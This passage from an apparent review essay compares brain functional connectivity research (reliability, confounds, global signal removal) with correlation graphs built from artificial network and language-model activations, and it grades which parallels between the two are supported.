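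In *The YOUth cohort study*, the average map of a group of adults correlated at 0.95 between two sessions, but the mean intraclass correlation of individual connections was only 0.36. The two differ because the group average mainly shows which connections are strong in nearly everyone, while the intraclass correlation measures whether one person's connection stays stronger than another's. *Graph Theoretical Analysis of Functional Brain Networks* found a lower mean intraclass correlation of around 0.25 across 4,005 connections.

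Scanner noise is not the only cause. In the simulation by Honey and colleagues, maps from two consecutive eight-minute periods had correlations of only 0.69 to 0.80. One reason is that brain activity changes slowly, so successive measurements contain much of the same information. If each of two unrelated signals has a correlation of $\rho$ with its own value one step earlier, and this memory fades steadily, the effective number of independent samples is about

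$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, 500 time points are worth only about 52 independent ones.

Head movement, heartbeat and breathing can make signals from unrelated brain regions correlate. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* tested whether different ways of processing scans limit the effects of movement, give consistent results and remain sensitive to real differences. Most of them failed at least one of these criteria.

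One common remedy is to remove the global signal, the average activity of the whole brain, but this can remove real neural activity too. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the 239 statistics were to one another. The pattern of similarities barely changed when they divided the brain differently, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 with the original pattern. It changed more when they removed the global signal, with a correlation of 0.82.

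In *Age-Related Differences in Test-Retest Reliability in Resting-State Brain Functional Connectivity*, removing the global signal lowered the average intraclass correlation from 0.39 to 0.32 in younger adults and from 0.37 to 0.27 in older ones. The drop does not prove that removing the signal was a mistake, because if some people consistently move more than others, the false correlations from their movement will also be repeatable. For this reason, Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019), in *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity*, warn against improving reliability at the expense of validity.

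### Which problems disappear in an artificial network?

| Problem in brain research | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| The blood signal measures neural activity indirectly | Disappears, because researchers can record every activation exactly |
| Head movement and heartbeat create false correlations | Disappears |
| Nobody knows the complete wiring | Disappears, because researchers can read every weight |
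| Successive samples are not independent | Disappears for randomly chosen images, but remains for the tokens of a text |
| A second scan gives a different map | Disappears for the same network and inputs, but new inputs or retraining can change the graph |
| A global influence affects many nodes at once | Remains, for example when images differ in contrast |
| Indirect routes and common causes create correlations | Remains |
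| Results depend on the choice of nodes and statistic | Remains |

Image contrast is a global influence that can raise or lower many units' activations together. If each unit's activation is the sum of a shared contrast effect and an independent response with the same variance, every pair of units has a correlation of 0.5, even though their independent responses are unrelated. Giving all images the same contrast would remove this shared effect, but neuroscientists cannot stop a volunteer's heartbeat from affecting measurements of brain activity.

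Subtracting the average activation of all units from each unit, which is roughly equivalent to removing the global signal, would introduce a smaller error. If $M$ units are independent and equally variable, this subtraction gives every pair a correlation of $-1/(M-1)$, which is −0.5 for three units but only −0.0025 for 400.

### Task-driven brain studies and recurrent networks

Brain activity in response to stimuli is a better match for a feedforward network than activity at rest, but common methods discard the response that the stimuli evoke. In the experiment with faces and scenes, Turk-Browne's group removed this evoked response and correlated the rest. The same procedure would leave nothing to correlate in a deterministic network. A fair comparison would keep the evoked response. Researchers could show people the same images repeatedly, average each region's response to each image, and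 correlate the averages between regions. These signal correlations would be defined in the same way as those in an artificial network that received the same images.

Turk-Browne also describes studies that correlate a speaker's brain activity with a listener's. Spontaneous activity should not be correlated between two people, so correlations between brains are another way to isolate the response to a shared stimulus.

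Task studies support one argument for using graphs, that connectivity can show differences between tasks that are less visible in activity. Rasero and colleagues compared trials with and without misleading information in two tasks. The resulting changes in regional brain activity were very similar across the tasks (correlation 0.87), but the changes in functional connectivity were less similar (0.65). Noisier estimates for individual connections could explain part of this gap. In an artificial network, however, correlations can change while average activations stay the same, even without noise. For example, if two units have activations (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) on one set of images, and (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) on another, each unit's average stays at 0.5 but their correlation changes from +1 to −1.

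Recurrent networks, in which activity can return to units that were active earlier, would allow a closer comparison with the brain at rest. They can remain active without a changing input, and the delays between their units are meaningful. In the simulation by Honey and colleagues, for example, 998 connected nodes influenced one another over time. When the results were averaged into 66 regions, the simulation's functional connectivity correlated with the real brain's at 0.70 for directly connected pairs of regions, but only 0.23 for indirectly connected pairs. Songdechakraiwut and Wu mention recurrent networks as a possible extension of their method but did not test any.

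### Language models and the order of tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence, so its activations resemble a time series. Zheng and colleagues used this parallel to build a separate graph for each passage. Because the weights stay fixed between passages, these graphs are closer to what brain researchers mean by "dynamic" than graphs from successive training epochs are.

They then tested whether the graph for a passage could be used to predict the model's perplexity on it, which is low when the model gives the actual next tokens a high probability. For each model, they collected about 10,000 passages, trained simple predictors on 80% of them and tested the predictors on the rest. For three models with up to 0.5 billion parameters, predictors that used the correlations had an $R^2$ of 0.85 to 0.91, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for predictors that used activations. After the researchers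 removed 99% of the edges, the $R^2$ was still above 0.6. Sparse graphs also worked for larger models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The graph clearly contains information about performance, but it has an advantage over the average activations it is compared with. In Pythia-160M, each layer has 768 average activations, one per neuron, and 294,528 correlations between pairs of neurons. Even 1% of the correlations is almost four times the number of activations. The correlations also describe how activity varies over the passage, which average activations do not. The variance of each neuron's activation would have been a useful baseline.

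Simple properties of the text may also explain some of the result. A repetitive passage is easy to predict, and its correlations may be strong because the same few activation patterns recur. Predicting perplexity from measures of repetition alone would give a baseline for judging how much the graph adds to the prediction.

Correlations had a smaller advantage over activations when Zheng and colleagues used them to predict facts about the subject of a text. For the release year of artworks, the best predictor based on correlations had an $R^2$ of 0.54 in GPT-2, compared with 0.34 for activations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the values were 0.55 and 0.46. Correlations were also better at distinguishing true from false answers to 817 questions, with accuracy gains of up to 9.73%. The researchers supplied these answers, so the test concerned falsehoods in the model's input rather than its output.

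The most direct parallel with the brain is a proposed "default network" in language models. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 neurons with the strongest overall correlations in an average graph were also hubs in every individual graph. Brain networks likewise keep much of their organisation across tasks, but the brain's default network is a particular set of regions that correlate strongly at rest, and a language model has no resting state. Each set of hubs also came from graphs of a single model, so the result is comparable to one person reading many texts and does not show that different models have similar hubs.

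A few extreme activations could also produce stable hubs. Suppose two neurons have uncorrelated activations with a variance of 1 over 500 tokens, except that both reach 100 on the first token. That token adds about $100^2/500 = 20$ to their covariance and to each variance, so their correlation is about 20/21, or 0.95. If the same neurons have extreme activations on the first token of every passage, they will look like hubs in every graph. Recomputing the graphs without that token would test this explanation.

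These graphs also do not make full use of the sequence, because Pearson correlation ignores order. Delayed correlations would be more informative, especially because a token in a model such as GPT-2 can affect later tokens but not earlier ones. They still could not prove that one neuron influences another, because an earlier word may affect both neurons at different times.

### Sorting the claims

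Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, describe functional connectivity as a good starting point for studying interactions in the brain, but argue that causal interactions should be central. The same standard is reasonable for comparisons with artificial networks:

| Claim | Support from the comparison | Evidence that would help |
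|---|---|---|
| Correlations can reveal differences that average activations miss | Supported | Tests of whether those differences affect the output |
| Strong correlations do not reliably indicate direct connections | Supported | None needed for the general claim |
| Brains and language models both have hubs that persist across conditions | Suggested | Graphs without extreme activations, and matched hubs in separately trained models |
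| An image network groups its responses in a way that resembles the visual system | Suggested | Signal correlations from people and networks that received the same images |
| A feedforward network has a counterpart of the brain's resting-state organisation | Not justified | A recurrent network with spontaneous activity |
| Cycles in a correlation graph show feedback | Not justified | Directed connections and interventions |
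| Similar graph statistics mean that brains and artificial networks process information in the same way | Not justified | Matching effects when researchers disturb corresponding parts of both systems |
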